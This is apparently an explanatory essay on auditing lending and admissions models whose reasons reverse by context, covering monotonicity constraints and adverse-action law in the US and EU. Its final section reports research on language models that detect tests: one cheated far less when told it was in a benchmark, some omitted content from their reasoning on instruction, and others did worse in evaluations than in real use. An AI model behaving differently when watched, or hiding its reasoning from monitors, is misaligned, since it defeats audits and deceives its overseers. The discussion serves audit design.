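The advantage shrinks as the number of contexts grows. Two yes-or-no conditions make four contexts, but ten make 1,024. At 25 files per context, the auditor would then need 25,600 files, and the lender won't have any for some combinations. An auditor can invent files to fill the gaps, but some would describe applicants who could not exist, such as someone who joined an employer a month ago and has had a pay rise there every year for a decade.

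Direct queries also miss whatever the auditor does not think to test. Without the interaction search, the first row would have suggested that full-time workers gain from moving to better pay, although the older ones do not. The search can also miss an effect that changes sides only when three or four conditions hold at once.

### Which reversals are acceptable?

The audit found three reversals. A job change counts for full-time workers if their pay rose and against them if it fell. Among people whose pay rose, a job change counts for full-time workers and against part-time ones. Among full-time workers whose pay rose, it counts for younger people and against older ones. These reversals are much alike as measurements, but most people would accept the first, because pay directly affects whether someone can repay. Many would object to the third, and people could accept or reject the second.

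Checking the model's accuracy does not settle whether the second reversal is fair. Suppose part-time workers who change jobs do default more often, even when their pay has risen. A lender could defend the reversal as sound prediction. A critic could reply that the pattern comes from mothers moving to jobs with shorter hours, and that a lender should not penalize women for it. The two may agree on every figure and still disagree about what makes a refusal fair.

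University admissions raise the same difficulty. A model might count a paid job during school in favour of applicants from poor families and against those from rich ones. Someone who thinks admission should reward effort in hard circumstances may approve, but someone who thinks an achievement should count the same for every applicant will not. Running the model again would not change either person's mind.

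The standard has to come from a law, a policy or an argument outside the method, and it can change while the model stays the same. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be discriminatory because of its consequences for a protected group. The second reversal could have supported a complaint on that basis if it fell mainly on women. A new rule removed those references from 21 July, while the effect for part-time workers stayed at −8. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not share the regulator's reading of the Act.

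The third reversal shows that a standard can be hard to apply even when everyone accepts it. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, but the system may not assign a negative value to the age of an applicant who is 62 or over. Anyone can check this in a scorecard that gives age its own points. In the invented model, suppose that being 62 or over adds 4 points for full-time workers with higher pay who kept their jobs. The job-change effect is 15 points lower for older people, so being 62 or over subtracts 11 points for such workers who changed jobs. If a fifth of the older workers in this full-time, higher-pay group changed jobs, the average effect of age is 0.8(4) + 0.2(−11) = +1. The lender could report that age helps older applicants on average, even though every older job-changer in this group would lose points for it.

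An auditor can at least publish the measured effects separately from the standard used to judge them, and name whoever chose the standard. This keeps disagreements about the effects apart from disagreements about the standard. It also helps to write the standard before the audit. If a lender has already said that pay may change how a job move counts but age may not, it will find it harder to make up a justification afterward for whatever the results are.

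### Forbidding a feature to change sides

A lender can avoid reversals altogether by building a model that cannot contain them. A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of a feature i: if its value rises from xᵢ to xᵢ′ while all the others stay at x₋ᵢ, then

f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≥ f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

for every possible x₋ᵢ. Reversing the inequality gives a feature that can never raise the output. Popular software for boosted trees offers this as a setting. The condition is the one that Berker calls quasi-additivity, applied to the features of a model instead of to reasons.

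Such a model is much easier to explain. With a single reference and interventional replacement, the Shapley value of a constrained feature is an average of effects that all have the same sign or are zero. So the score cannot have the wrong sign for a move between the reference and the actual value, and it is zero only if every effect in the average is zero. Conditional scores have no such guarantee, as the coaching example showed. An applicant can also be sure that raising a feature with a positive constraint will never lower her points, though it may not raise them if the output is flat at that value.

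The price is that the model can no longer represent a reason that really does change sides. Suppose the lender's scores match the actual chances of repayment, and that in each context equally many people changed jobs and stayed. If the lender refits the model with a constraint and minimises squared error, it has to pool any two groups that stand in the forbidden order:

| Context | No constraint: stayed, changed | Change cannot raise the score | Change cannot lower the score |
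|---|---|---|---|
| full time, pay rose | 70, 76 | 73, 73 | 70, 76 |
| full time, pay fell | 62, 50 | 62, 50 | 56, 56 |
| part time, pay rose | 66, 58 | 66, 58 | 62, 62 |
| part time, pay fell | 58, 48 | 58, 48 | 53, 53 |

If a job change can't lower the score, the refused woman scores 62 and gets her loan. But a full-time worker who kept his job at lower pay drops from 62 to 56 and loses his loan, although his original score was correct. Preventing a job change from raising the score alters no decisions in this table, but it takes away 3 points that people who moved to better jobs had earned.

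Constraints are worth their drawbacks for features like income, where people agree on the direction of the effect and a reversal is probably a flaw in the fit. Hardly anyone would defend refusing a loan because the applicant earns too much, yet one of Cheon and colleagues' models would have approved an applicant after a fall in income but not after a rise. Constraints suit moral judgments less well. A rule that pleasure can never lower an act's rating would stop a model from counting a torturer's enjoyment against the torture.

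A designer can keep both the constraint and the correct judgment by changing the features, for example by giving "moved to better pay" a positive constraint and "moved to worse pay" a negative one. Atomists save a reason from its exceptions in the same way, and both approaches have the drawback of hiding the interaction in the definitions.

Constraints also allow unequal treatment. A model in which job changes can only lower the score may subtract 1 point for full-time workers and 12 for part-time workers. A critic would have as much reason to object to this difference as to a reversal.

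### What lenders have to tell people

American lenders have a duty to give refused applicants the principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that duty, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, and more than four are unlikely to help. But a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

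So American law requires a list of factors, but the list need not say whether each one counted for or against the applicant. Readers can usually guess the direction, but they may guess wrong when a feature changes sides, and an applicant who acts on a wrong guess could end up worse off. The Act's legislative history suggests a fuller explanation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 passage about people who would benefit from learning that the reason was their "short residence in the area" or "recent change of employment". Even that would not be enough for the woman in the example, whose change of employment counted against her only because she works part time.

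The official interpretation also suggests two ways to pick the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two comparisons need not produce the same list. Both assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. In the invented model, a job change has no points of its own because it is worth +6 or −8 depending on hours, so the lender would first have to choose an attribution method. The interpretation accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

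CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A note added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them. On 12 May 2025 the regulator withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Although the regulator's explicit warning about tools such as SHAP is no longer in force, lenders would still be unwise to send out reasons they have not checked against the model.

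Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This should help someone whose file wrongly records a pay cut, but the right to see the inputs does not include an explanation of how the AI combined them.

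European law comes closer to requiring such an account. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

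A direct query measures the effect of a variation in the data. A lender could write to the refused borrower that she would have scored 66 if she had kept her job and 76 if she had worked full time, and that either change would have secured the loan. To show how the two reasons combine, the lender could add that a job change adds points for full-time workers and removes them for part-time workers. The judgment does not clearly require this addition, but it is hard to see how anyone could convey the "principles actually applied" to her without it.

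Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The systems it covers include those for credit scoring and for admission to schools and universities. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". Courts have yet to settle whether that phrase means only a list of the most important factors or also includes the relations between them. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the ruling in C-203/22 may matter more for credit decisions.

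The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. That proposal covered the section that defines high-risk systems. Article 86 uses that definition, so when borrowers can rely on the article depends on the amendment's final wording.

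### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an ensemble of decision trees, a language model that assesses applications or judges described acts may be able to tell an auditor's file from a real one. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This matters for audits that use vignettes.

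A language model's suspicion that it is being tested does not distort an audit if it shifts every score equally. Suppose a lender's model takes 8 points from part-time workers who change jobs, and an auditor compares two part-time workers' files that differ only in a job change. If the model also marks every applicant 5 points lower when it suspects a test, the difference between the files is still 8. But if the suspicion makes the model ignore job changes, the auditor will measure no effect, while part-time workers who change jobs will still lose 8 points when they apply to the lender. Being under test is then another context that can cancel a reason's effect, or even reverse it, and the auditor sees the model's answers only in that context.

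The evidence on how much test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Anthropic connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimated the size or direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one environment.

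A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the true objective and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions.

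That is a particular worry for audits of contested reasons, because their purpose is often easy to guess. A short vignette that mentions an applicant's sex, a job change and little else looks like a fairness test. The studies above mostly concern agents working on long tasks, and a loan file may give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but an auditor can't assume so. It would be safer to alter real files as little as possible and send them through the lender's own system alongside ordinary applications. The auditor could also follow Hsu and Arnesen's experiment and vary the prompt's stated purpose as another factor in the design. If the effect of a job change differs between prompts that describe a fairness test, an arithmetic test and no test, the vignettes are a poor guide to how the model treats customers.

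Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is a weaker check than it used to be. According to 凤凰网科技's report, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, whereas the previous limit was problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the model didn't suspect one.
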